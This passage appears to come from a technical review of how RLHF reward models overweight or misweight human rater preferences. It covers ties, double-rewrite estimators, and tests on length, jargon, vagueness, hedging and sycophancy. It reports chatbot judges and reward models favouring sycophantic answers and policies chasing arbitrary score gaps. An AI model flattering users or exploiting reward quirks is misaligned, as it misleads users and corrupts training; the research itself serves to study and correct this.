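For a larger test, they used the 102 "Ties" prompts in *RewardBench 2*, a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote these prompts by hand with some help from AI models. A typical example is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. The benchmark's own scoring depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one exceeds the spread among the correct answers. A reward model can therefore give correct answers widely different scores without penalty, as long as the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is even wider.

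Viswanathan and colleagues object that this is too lenient. Reinforcement learning algorithms compare each response's score with a baseline, often the average of a batch, so even a modest lead among equally good answers gives the policy something to pursue. They measured discriminative ability and specificity on the same prompts, counting two scores as tied if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt:

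| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

In more than half of the equal pairs, the scores differed by more than the tolerance. The percentages depend on the 10% tolerance, which Viswanathan and colleagues chose because it gave the unmodified scores their best results in most settings. In the uniform-noise model, two touching bands of scores, each of width s, have a total spread of 2s, so the tolerance is 0.2s. The formulas then give a discriminative ability of 98% and a specificity of 36%, not far from the measurements. So the results are roughly what one would expect if scores varied as much within each class as the classes differed on average.

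Viswanathan and colleagues assumed, without asking raters, that all correct answers are equally good and all incorrect answers equally bad, though a near miss may be better than nonsense. Someone who asks for a Wimbledon winner may well be happier with a singles champion, and raters might quite reliably choose Djokovic over Farah. A gap of 18 would still be absurd, but a small gap could accurately predict their choices.

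*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring equality. It uses MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each pair of responses and could declare a tie. On pairs that most raters called tied, a Skywork reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 0.76 probability of being chosen by a rater, nearly as high as the 0.84 on pairs with a clear human preference. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on all the individual ratings was much less confident about ties, at 0.58.

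These probabilities are for the response the model favoured, so they cannot fall below 0.5, and any variation in scores pushes the average above 0.5. The minority of raters who did not declare a tie may also have leaned one way, which would justify a small gap. Neither point does much to explain 0.76, which means odds of about three to one.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from 25 people per example on open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Reward models matched human ratings less well when responses had similar overall quality but people's tastes differed. This weakness is related to overweighting, but poor agreement with ratings could come from scores that are too far apart or in the wrong order.

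### Are differences that raters cannot perceive real differences?

A simple argument for calling fine-grained scores an error is that if raters cannot tell two responses apart, the responses are equally good, so a reward model that scores them differently must be wrong. Viswanathan and colleagues make a similar argument when they defend their whole-number utilities by saying that people can perceive only limited differences between responses.

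Limited perception does not by itself produce classes of equal quality. If every pair of cups that Luce's coffee drinker cannot tell apart had to receive equal scores, all 401 cups would score the same, although the drinker prefers the first to the last. A continuous score with small steps represents this drinker better than any set of classes, provided that gaps below the drinker's margin count as ties. The tolerance ε can serve as that margin, but the theorem about two-valued scores does not apply because there is no natural cut-off.

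Even when raters cannot tell two responses apart, the responses may not be equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. A response may be fluent but subtly misleading, or a plan may look helpful but carry a risk that appears only much later. If raters split evenly because none of them checked a date that one response got wrong, a reward model that scored the accurate response higher would be right. Zhang and colleagues also note that raters can find errors difficult to detect.

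A tie also doesn't always mean that raters saw no difference. *EditReward* (2025), which trains a reward model for edited images, notes that images tied on overall quality often have different strengths. One may follow the instruction better while the other looks better. The paper turns such a tie into two training examples with opposite labels. If the model gives each image a single overall score, these labels pull the gap between the two scores towards zero, even though people can easily tell the images apart.

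If two responses really are equally good, though, whether unequal scores do any harm depends on how the scores are used. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one loses nothing when an arbitrary difference in scores decides between equally good responses. In reinforcement learning, the same arbitrary difference recurs over many thousands of responses, and the policy moves towards whatever property raises the score.

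Some developers see tied scores as the defect. *IRPM* (2026) describes a reward model that scores each response against a rubric and gives both responses in a pair exactly the same score 8.2% of the time. The paper takes these ties as a sign that discrimination could improve. Averaging eight sampled scores per response reduced the ties to 0.47%. But averaging breaks exact ties whenever the sampled scores vary a little, whether or not one response is better, so the reduction is not evidence that the model found real differences in quality.

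### Which standard should the scores meet?

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing scores with different things. One can ask whether a score predicts the labels that raters gave, whether it predicts what they would choose with full attention, or whether it tracks what benefits the people who use the responses. These can come apart:

| Case | Labels given | Choice with full attention | Benefit to users |
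|---|---|---|---|
| Raters split evenly because nobody checks a wrong date | No gap | Accurate response ahead | Accurate response ahead, if the date matters |
| Raters choose technical wording 55% of the time | Technical wording ahead by 0.20 | Unclear, and possibly plain wording | Depends on what the reader knows |
| Students choose a finished essay over advice on writing one 80% of the time | Essay ahead by 1.39 | Probably the essay | Perhaps the advice |

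Labels are the easiest standard to apply because they are already available. The training loss is also defined by them, so any departure from them is a fault that arose in building the reward model. Overshoot is therefore best defined against the labels. But this standard can't reveal the raters' own mistakes. Xing shows that if raters consistently favor, say, familiar formats, a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent that bias exactly. The scores then fit the labels perfectly but still rank the worse response first whenever the bias outweighs the difference in quality that raters noticed.

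Labels also record less than raters know. If the interface allows no tie, a rater who would accept either "red" or "green" as a colour of the rainbow has to pick one. If they pick "red", their label looks the same as one from a rater who accepts only "red". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that forced choices lose information in this way even when raters make no errors. Viswanathan and colleagues use the same idea to argue that average preferences among equally useful answers should usually be equal, and that differences come from personal context, differing interpretations or harmful biases.

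Xing's standard, which he calls deliberative reward, is the choice people would make after processing all the relevant information. It handles the wrong date correctly, and it is the more natural standard for oversensitivity because the meaning of "equally good" doesn't depend on what hurried raters noticed. But nobody observes these choices directly. Correctness is a reasonable substitute for short factual questions, which is why the "Ties" prompts are so simple, but it is little help in comparing two well-written essays.

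Benefit to users is even harder to measure, because people can think carefully and still choose something that serves them badly, as the student with the finished essay may do. Finding out whether a choice helped them would require following what happens afterwards. Technical wording might also help a specialist and hinder a beginner, in which case no single amount of credit for it would be correct.

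### What many raters can detect together

The strongest argument against calling a reward model oversensitive is that a discrimination threshold applies to one person, while a reward model learns from many. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of picking the better response, the majority of 401 raters is right about 98% of the time. A reward model that combines thousands of comparisons may therefore correctly rank responses that no single rater could rank reliably, and this added reliability is desirable.

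This seems right about ranking, but it does not justify a large score gap. More data makes the estimate of 0.20 more precise but does not raise it. A reward model that gives such a faint preference a credit of 0.60 overweights it, even if the preference is real.

There must also be enough data. Detecting a rate of 55% with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,050 independent choices. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports how many judgements it takes to detect differences between language models in Chatbot Arena. At the 10th percentile of preference margins, where preferences are among the weakest, the same 90% probability takes 186 judgements if one discards ties and 300 if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. Ties were most common where preferences were weakest, so discarding them makes weak preferences look stronger than they are. A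 reward model can combine comparisons from many prompts, but this helps only to the extent that the feature has a similar effect in all of them.

Pooling raters' judgments cancels errors that differ from rater to rater, but not errors that raters share. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, people tended to prefer the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, and asking more people would only have strengthened the false conclusion that this pair was better. Likewise, if raters choose the response with more technical words 55% of the time, they may be faintly perceiving something good about the response, or they may share a habit of treating such words as a sign of expertise.

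Closer attention should help to distinguish a real advantage from a superficial cue. If raters faintly perceive a real advantage, their preference should grow when they have more time, better tools or a more obvious version of the same difference, whereas a preference based on a superficial cue should shrink or reverse. The little evidence on vocabulary suggests a superficial cue, since raters turned against jargon when rewriting made it more obvious, and perhaps against the word "nuanced" too. A clearer order of sentences might be a real advantage. Even if raters can't say why they prefer it, a reward model should give it weight if their preference strengthens as they read more carefully.

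## What tests on matched pairs have found

Matched pairs can show whether raters like technical words or something that tends to come with them, but only if the two versions of a response are identical apart from those words. Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the response, and it tends to change other things too.

### Rewriting a response twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (*RATE*) to cancel those unwanted changes. It estimates how much a reward model's score rises or falls, on average, when a response gains a feature and everything else stays the same.

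Their main test uses a feature that should have no effect at all: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They misspelled some of the words in the reviews that did, so that spelling and first letter went together. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change how it began. GPT-4o corrected the spelling too, although nobody had asked it to. One review went through these stages:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Spelling | Score |
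|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see smoe of…") | Yes | Poor | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see some of…") | No | Correct | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite ("It was great to see some of…") | Yes | Correct | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that it has no effect.

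The algebra is short. Suppose that the score is a sum a + b, where a depends on the feature and b on whatever else the rewriter may change. The original scores a(vowel) + b(misspelled), the first rewrite a(consonant) + b(corrected), and the second a(vowel) + b(corrected). Subtracting the first rewrite from the original leaves

a(vowel) − a(consonant) + b(misspelled) − b(corrected)

whereas subtracting it from the second rewrite leaves only a(vowel) − a(consonant). The method spoils both versions in the same way and then compares them.

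As Reber and colleagues misspelled more of the words, the estimate from single rewrites fell further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero. In a second check, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, since a review's length should hardly affect whether it sounds positive. As they increased the share of long reviews that were positive, the single-rewrite estimate fell, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

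The proof that the errors cancel assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they contribute to the score separately from the feature. Spelling corrections meet the first condition because GPT-4o corrects spelling in both directions, but other side effects probably don't. If a rewriter makes a response more precise when it adds technical words and less precise when it removes them, the two rewrites differ in precision as well as vocabulary, and repeated rewriting doesn't remove that difference from the estimate. Reber and colleagues say their theorem shows that the method can work under some conditions, and they accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

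Reber and colleagues also applied the method to several leading reward models. The simple comparison of responses with and without a feature gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. They suggest that much of the reported bias towards long responses may be an artefact of the simple comparison. But they didn't ask any raters to judge the rewritten pairs, so their estimates measure how much a model rewards length without showing whether that amount is right.

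### Five features, with raters

Bharadwaj and colleagues also included human raters in their tests, which covered five features that language models tend to overuse: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (a preference for many broad claims over a few specific ones).

The tests for length, lists and jargon used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. The test for sycophancy used 100 questions that were generated to express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The test for vagueness used 100 questions about research on language processing, on the reasoning that a scientific question calls for a specific answer. People wrote 78 of these.

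GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites form the pair. Reber and colleagues run their procedure in both directions, starting from responses with the feature and from responses without it. Here, the plain version has always been rewritten one more time than the other, so any other change from that extra rewrite can be mistaken for an effect of removing the feature.

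The instructions also change more than one feature at a time. To remove jargon, GPT-4o was told to use "simple, commonly used language" that non-experts could easily understand, which is a request for readability as much as for fewer technical words. In the paper's illustration of length, the short version says that exercise reduces stress, while the long version mentions 30 minutes of daily activity and "notable reductions in cortisol levels", so it contains more information and more jargon. In a printed example of vagueness, the specific answer is prose and the vague one is a bulleted list with headings. Reward models strongly favor lists, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for bullets.

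Three people judged each pair. For four of the features, they were Prolific workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, 300 per feature, who had passed a screening test for AI tasks. They chose a response or declared a tie, and justified their choice in writing. Judging vagueness needed expertise, so the authors did it themselves. They presumably knew what the study was about, and may well have recognised which version was meant to be worse.

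The reward models were four that developers had trained on the Skywork preference data, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. This table gives the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature won:

| Feature | Majority of raters | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| List formatting | About 89% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly below the raters |
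| Vagueness | Roughly 12–25% | About 61% |

The human figure for vagueness is inferred from the gaps between raters and reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average gap of 20.5 points across the five features, or 102.5 points in total. Length and jargon account for 53 of those points and lists for almost none, which leaves about 49 for vagueness and sycophancy. The gap for sycophancy was small, so vagueness accounts for most of the remainder.

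So the reward models favoured length, jargon and vagueness much more often than raters did. They matched raters on lists, and on sycophancy they erred, if anything, in the other direction. A general tendency to exaggerate whatever feature one cares to name would not produce this pattern. (The match on lists concerns only how often the list won, so the credit could still be too large.)

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, as judges. Each chatbot saw both responses and had to name the better one or call a tie. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, whereas human raters were evenly divided, and they departed furthest from raters on length and vagueness. It is odd that the chatbots and the reward models differed on sycophancy, because both start from similar language models. The difference might arise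 because the chatbots had been through a chatbot's whole training, while the reward models learned from one preference dataset, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Ties and indifferent raters

Every human percentage in the table depends on how the analysis treated ties. Under the paper's formula, a tied pair would count as a vote for the plain version, but the analysis seems to have left such pairs out. An appendix table of rater agreement excludes ties and three-way splits, which leaves 89 pairs for length and 91 for jargon. The human figures of 33.7% and 20.9% match 30 out of 89 and 19 out of 91, but no whole number of pairs out of 100. The reward models' 60.1% also fits four models scoring those 89 pairs (214 of 356), but doesn't fit 100 pairs.

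Leaving ties out makes preferences look stronger, but only slightly here. If each missing pair counted as half a win for each side, raters' preference for the longer version would rise from 33.7% to 35.5%, and for jargon from 20.9% to 23.5%.

The same appendix reports how much the three raters agreed, scoring a unanimous verdict as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so they would average 75%.

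| Feature | Pairs counted | Average agreement | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 14 |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% | 19 |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 29 |
| List formatting | 95 | 80.7% | 40 |
| Vagueness | 98 | 85.7% | 56 |

On sycophancy, the raters' votes split evenly overall, and they were unanimous no more often than chance would produce. Perhaps the raters couldn't see the difference, since GPT-4o had instructions not to be "over the top" when it added the flattery. They may also have seen it and not cared, or some may like being agreed with while others dislike it. A same–different question would have helped distinguish these explanations, and the raters' written justifications might still help a little.

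Agreement on length was no better, but the majority of raters preferred the shorter version in 59 of 89 pairs, about three standard errors from an even split. With three raters per pair, a weak individual preference could produce this result. If each rater independently had about a 39% chance of choosing the longer version in every pair, majorities would choose it in 33.7% of pairs. The corresponding individual chance for jargon is about 30%. In score units, a calibrated reward model would then subtract roughly 0.45 for the added length and 0.87 for the added jargon. These estimates are rough, but they are more informative than the majorities. A reward model that scores the longer version higher in 60% of pairs typically rewards added length when it should penalize it.

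### What the disagreement rate measures

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. They call this rate miscalibration and say it would be zero for an ideal model.

Zero is not attainable when raters are close to indifferent. Suppose that the majority in each pair is effectively a coin flip. A reward model that always prefers the featured version will disagree with it half the time, and so will one that never does, and so will one that picks at random. In general, if the model favours the featured version in a share m of pairs, the majority favours it in a share h, and the two have nothing to do with each other from pair to pair, they disagree at a rate of

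m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

When h is one half, the rate of disagreement is one half for any value of m. A high rate of disagreement can therefore mean that raters did not perceive the feature, and it does not by itself show how much weight a reward model gives that feature.

The two shares also set a minimum. If the model favours jargon in 47.5% of pairs and the majority in 20.9%, they must disagree in at least 26.6%. The measured rates can be set against both benchmarks:

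| Feature | Minimum | If unrelated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 26% | 53% | Below 44% |
| List formatting | About 0% | 19% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 27% | 49% | Above 50% |
| Sycophancy | Small | 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | 36–49% | 56–58% | Above 50% |

(The paper's text gives no rate for length. The ceiling of 44% follows from the average and the other four.)

On sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with human raters in 40.6% of pairs. The raters split evenly on these pairs, so a model making unrelated choices would have disagreed in about half of them. On jargon, the reward models did no better than unrelated choices would. Raters accepted the technical version in 19 pairs and rejected it in 72, and the models' scores did not reflect whatever distinguished the two groups.

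If raters' preferences were equally strong in every pair, a model that always sided with their general preference on each feature would still disagree with the majority in 33.7% of pairs for length, 20.9% for jargon and about half for sycophancy. Its average across all features would be 25% to 28%. The reward models disagree with the majority in 39.4% of pairs, which is about 12 points worse. That gap seems a fairer measure of their failure than the full 39.4%.

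The correlations in the paper call for similar care. For each pair, Bharadwaj and colleagues took the difference between the two responses in the amount of the feature and correlated it with which response won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for raters and +0.36 for reward models. It would be natural to conclude that raters hardly care about these features. But when just one response in each pair has a yes-or-no feature, and it comes first as often as second, the correlation is simply

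2 × (share of wins) − 1

That would be about −0.58 for raters and −0.05 for the models on jargon, and about +0.79 for both on lists. An average of −0.12 can thus hide a strong liking for lists and a strong dislike of jargon.

Unlike the other features, length varies by degrees. The paper reports that length had a correlation of −0.09 with raters' choices and 0.67 with reward models' scores. Random noise in raters' votes could shrink their correlation towards zero, so some of this gap would appear even with a well-calibrated model, whose scores don't have such noise. But with around 90 pairs, noise couldn't turn a true correlation of 0.67 into −0.09, so on these pairs at least, the models' scores depended on length in a way that raters' choices did not.

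### Does isolating a feature change how raters see it?

The raters in the experiment favoured jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 54.4% in the Skywork training labels, and lists about 89% of the time, compared with 65.5%. The experiment's figures are majorities of three raters, which slightly exaggerates the difference for lists, since a rate of 65.5% per rater would produce majorities of about 73%. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length, sycophancy and vagueness correlated with choices to much the same degree in the experiment and the training labels.

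They suggest that rewriting makes a feature more salient by isolating it. A technical word is one of dozens of differences in an ordinary comparison, but it may be the only one in a rewritten pair. Raters also had instructions to pay close attention to content and formatting and to give detailed reasons.

Greater salience could well be part of the explanation, but on its own it should strengthen a preference that raters already have, as it may have done with lists, rather than reverse it. Explaining the reversal for jargon requires a further assumption, either that raters like technical words only when they don't notice them, or that the words themselves didn't cause the original 54.4%. The second seems at least as likely, since jargon in the training data probably came with better-informed answers.

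The amount of jargon also matters. The paper's sample rewrite changes healthy blood pressure to "hemodynamic homeostasis", a phrase most people would notice and few would like.

The experiment tested only one level of substitution, a high one. Testing versions with one, three and ten substituted terms would help to decide between these explanations. If raters like jargon they don't notice, they should choose the version with one substituted term more than 50% of the time and choose the jargon version less often as terms are added, whereas if the jargon never helped, their preference should start at 50%.

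The reward models favor jargon much more than the new raters do. But overshoot is measured against the labels the models learned from, and by that standard a rate of 47.5% is not an exaggeration. The models may have learned a mild association from their data that doesn't hold once a rewriter isolates the jargon.

The evidence for overshoot is stronger for length. Length correlated only weakly with the labels in the training sample, about as weakly as with the new raters' choices, but the models' preferences on the rewritten pairs followed length closely. This still isn't conclusive, because long responses in the training data may have had faults that made them lose. A model could then correctly learn to credit length and penalise the faults.

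### Tests against correct answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoid the difficulties with raters by not using them. They test reward models mostly on questions with known answers and check whether an irrelevant feature makes a model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Their results therefore show errors of judgement but provide little evidence about whether a model exaggerates what raters want.

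The tests covered five reward models: three second-generation Skywork models, one model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

For length, they used school mathematics problems. A language model produced a correct solution and an incorrect one, each under 200 words on average, then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

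| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and picked the correct one when it was longer. The four newer models instead penalise padding so heavily that they often prefer a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues think the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the bias towards length.

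A reward model can reasonably penalize padding, since the raters of Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly preferred shorter versions too, but it should not penalize padding more than incorrectness. The comparison is also flawed because only the padded solution was rewritten. Fein and colleagues did not rewrite twice, so their measured effect of length includes anything else that the padding changed, including any errors it introduced into the mathematics.

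Their test of overconfidence has much cleaner pairs, because a template produces them. One version states the answer, and the other adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before it. If the answer is wrong, the hedged version should score at least as high as the plain one. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models scored the hedged version higher in fewer than 6% of cases, and Skywork-Llama-8B did so in 0.7%. When a correct answer was hedged, models preferred it to a plain wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

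The penalty hardly depended on whether the model could answer the question. The newer models preferred the plain version of the correct answer more than 99% of the time even on mathematics questions they got wrong. The one clear exception to the general pattern was the AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer in 62.6% of cases on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

Human raters may well dislike hedging too, so people would need to judge the same pairs to show whether the reward models penalize it more than raters do. The template is simple, so this experiment would be easy to run.

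In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They then correlated the preferred confidence level with whether the model had picked the right answer. The correlation ranged from zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

The order of the options in a question also affected scores. In multiple-choice questions, Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation across positions ranged from 0.8 percentage points, for Skywork-Llama-8B on general knowledge, to 27.7 for DeBERTa on mathematics. When they listed the options in a sentence instead, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last, though on another set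 of questions it did not differ at all. In this version of the test, only the question changes, so no property of the response could justify the difference.

For sycophancy, the user's message includes a guess at the answer. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right without a guess, then counted how often it preferred a response that agreed with the user:

| Reward model | User's guess is wrong | User's guess is right |
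|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The first column should be zero and the second 100%. DeBERTa sided with the user about equally often in both, as it would if it could not identify the correct answer. It was near chance on the mathematics problems, so many of the questions it got right may have been lucky guesses.

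These figures are consistent with the finding that reward models were no more sycophantic than raters, because the two studies tested different kinds of sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the tone of a response to someone's opinion, where a little extra warmth may do no harm. Fein and colleagues varied whether the response endorsed a false statement. A reward model can score agreement too highly even if flattery has no effect on its scores.

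Finally, Fein and colleagues measured how much a response resembles the writing of a particular language model, which raters could hardly perceive directly. They calculated the probability that each of ten language models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, assigned to each of 4,800 responses. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's figure, to separate text typical of one model from text that is merely common. The results correlated with the scores of all five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative.

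This is the paper's weakest evidence for a causal effect because it doesn't come from matched pairs. A model that writes well will assign high probability to good writing, so a reward model that scores good writing highly will appear to favour that model's style. Matched pairs would be hard to create by rewriting, because the rewrite would have to change which model a text resembles without changing its quality.

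## Why reward models overshoot their raters

The training loss has a built-in safeguard against overshoot. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, as in the pooling example earlier. When the loss is at its minimum, every feature in the sum satisfies

total of (difference in the feature) × (label − predicted probability) = 0

The total runs over all training pairs, and the label is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the equation means that the model's average predicted probability of raters choosing the response with the feature equals the rate at which they chose it, across the training pairs in which only one response has the feature. A neural network's last layer is also a weighted sum, so the same should hold for any feature that is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, if training reaches the minimum.

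Reward models can therefore overshoot their raters only where this condition fails or leaves room for error. Their predictions may be right on average but wrong for small or large differences. The pairs of interest may differ from the training pairs. Training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum, or the labels may not come from the raters.

### Pooling faint preferences

If raters choose the technical response 55% of the time, it takes about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of telling this preference from a coin flip at the 5% significance level. For a rate of 52%, it takes about 4,900. The usual formula is

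n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The number of comparisons needed to detect a lean grows roughly with the inverse square of its distance from 50%. A rater who makes a few dozen comparisons can't notice a slight lean in their own choices, but a preference dataset is large enough to reveal it. If a tenth of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset differed in technical vocabulary, the standard error of the estimated credit would be about 0.016, and the estimate would almost certainly fall between 0.15 and 0.25.

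Pooling thus explains sensitivity to faint features but not overshoot, since the estimate converges on the correct credit.

The reward model estimates credit less precisely for rarer features. With only 400 relevant pairs, the standard error is 0.10, so a true credit of 0.20 could easily be estimated as 0.05 or 0.35. These errors go in both directions and cancel across features. But researchers who look for surprisingly high credits will tend to pick features whose credit was overestimated, so they should expect some of the excess to vanish when they retrain on new data.

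### One score for small and large differences

Many features vary by degrees, and raters' response to them need not grow in step. Here is an invented example. In half the training pairs, the responses differ by 0.5 units of some feature and raters split evenly. In the other half, they differ by 2 units and raters choose the response with more of the feature 80% of the time. The model's score rises in a straight line, by b for each unit. The condition for the minimum is then

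0.5 × (0.5 − P(0.5b)) + 2 × (0.8 − P(2b)) = 0

where P is the logistic function, and the solution is b = 0.63. The last row of the table applies this slope to a difference that never occurred in training, supposing that raters would still choose the larger amount 80% of the time:

| Difference in the feature | Raters choose the larger amount | Log-odds of that rate | Score gap | Model's prediction |
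|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 58% |
| 2 units | 80% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 78% |
| 6 units | 80% | 1.4 | 3.8 | 98% |

The prediction is 8 points too high for small differences and 2 points too low for large ones. These errors balance in the fit because an error on a 2-unit pair counts four times as much as one on a 0.5-unit pair. The model's predictions therefore satisfy the condition on the average, but the model still truly overshoots its raters because it rewards small differences that they ignore.

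A more flexible score would not necessarily help. Suppose raters' preference rates depend only on the size of a difference, not on where it falls on the scale. If raters split evenly on differences of 0.5 units, a score that matches their choices must stay the same across each 0.5-unit step. As with Luce's coffee drinker, it must then also stay the same across four such steps, even though raters do have a preference when the difference is 2 units. A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a threshold below which differences don't affect preference, so it has to spread the preference for large differences over the small ones.

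The same problem arises at the other end. If raters choose the larger amount 80% of the time over each of three consecutive 2-unit steps, the score differences add up to 4.2 over 6 units, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose the larger amount 98% of the time across the full 6 units. If they would still choose it only 80% of the time, they are not following the model, and no set of scores can fit all of these rates.

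In other cases, how much raters care about a feature depends on its level. They may prefer a 100-word response to a 50-word one but not care whether a response has 500 words or 550. A flexible model can learn to level off its score at 500 words, but only if its training pairs include responses that long. It has to extrapolate to score anything longer than the responses in its training data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation, in which the score represents whatever criteria the raters applied to the responses they saw.

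The amount of overshoot this produces depends on the shape of raters' actual response, which nobody seems to have measured for length or vocabulary. Such overshoot would fit the loss of calibration that Bai and colleagues saw at high scores.

### Features that stand in for quality

Raters often judge things that a reward model cannot. Suppose that in every pair one response is accurate and the other is not, that one uses technical words and the other does not, and that the accurate response is the technical one 60% of the time. Raters choose the accurate response 80% of the time and pay no attention to vocabulary. The technical response then wins in

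0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

of pairs. A model that can judge accuracy will give it a credit of 1.39 and technical words nothing. A model that cannot judge accuracy will give technical words a credit of 0.24, the log-odds of 56%. A model with some grasp of accuracy will land in between.

Whether the 0.24 credit for technical words is overshoot depends on which pairs are being compared. It is the best available prediction for ordinary pairs like those in the training data. But when two responses are equally accurate and differ only in vocabulary, raters would split evenly, so the right credit is zero. The model rewards technical words because they tend to accompany accuracy, which raters like. This can happen even if the words themselves don't influence any rater at all, and the credit can be large if they are a reliable enough sign of accuracy.

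If this explanation is right, reward models that are worse at judging quality should rely more on such signs. The old DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues tested did rely more on length.

Newer models show a milder version of this effect. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of two sizes on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. They tested the models on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the more elaborate style belongs to the better response in easy pairs and to the worse response in hard pairs.

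| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |

If the score gaps follow a normal distribution, we can estimate how much style and quality each contributed. For the smaller model, the more elaborate style contributed about 0.8 standard deviations and the better content about 0.6. For the larger model, the two contributed about equally. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The figures show that style can outweigh correctness in a reward model, but they don't show how much weight raters would have given style, because no rater judged these pairs.

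### Shortcuts that are easy to learn

Even a reward model that could learn to judge accuracy may learn shortcuts first. A shortcut is a superficial feature that predicts the training labels but doesn't reliably indicate quality elsewhere. Length and formatting are typical shortcuts because a language model can represent them with little further training. Earlier research on neural networks found that gradient descent tends to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

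In the example above, a model that picks up vocabulary first will move its credit for technical words towards 0.24. As it begins to recognise accuracy, training lowers that credit, which returns to zero with enough data and updates. But only the pairs in which vocabulary and accuracy conflict push the credit down, and training may end before it reaches zero. Developers typically go through the data only once or twice. The Skywork models, for example, had two passes over about 82,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 1,280 updates. Any excess credit left at the end is true overshoot even on the training data, because a model at the minimum of the loss would not have it.

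There is little direct evidence about this order of events in reward models. Liu, Miao and colleagues measured how much the gap between a model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses changed when simple rules removed surface features of the chosen one, such as its formatting or stock phrases. Several kinds of removal changed the gap substantially and sometimes reversed the model's preference. They then gave the most sensitive pairs less weight in training. A model trained this way scored 73.1% on RM-Bench when they measured sensitivity throughout training, but only 66.4% when they measured it once beforehand, compared with 69.0% for a model trained normally.

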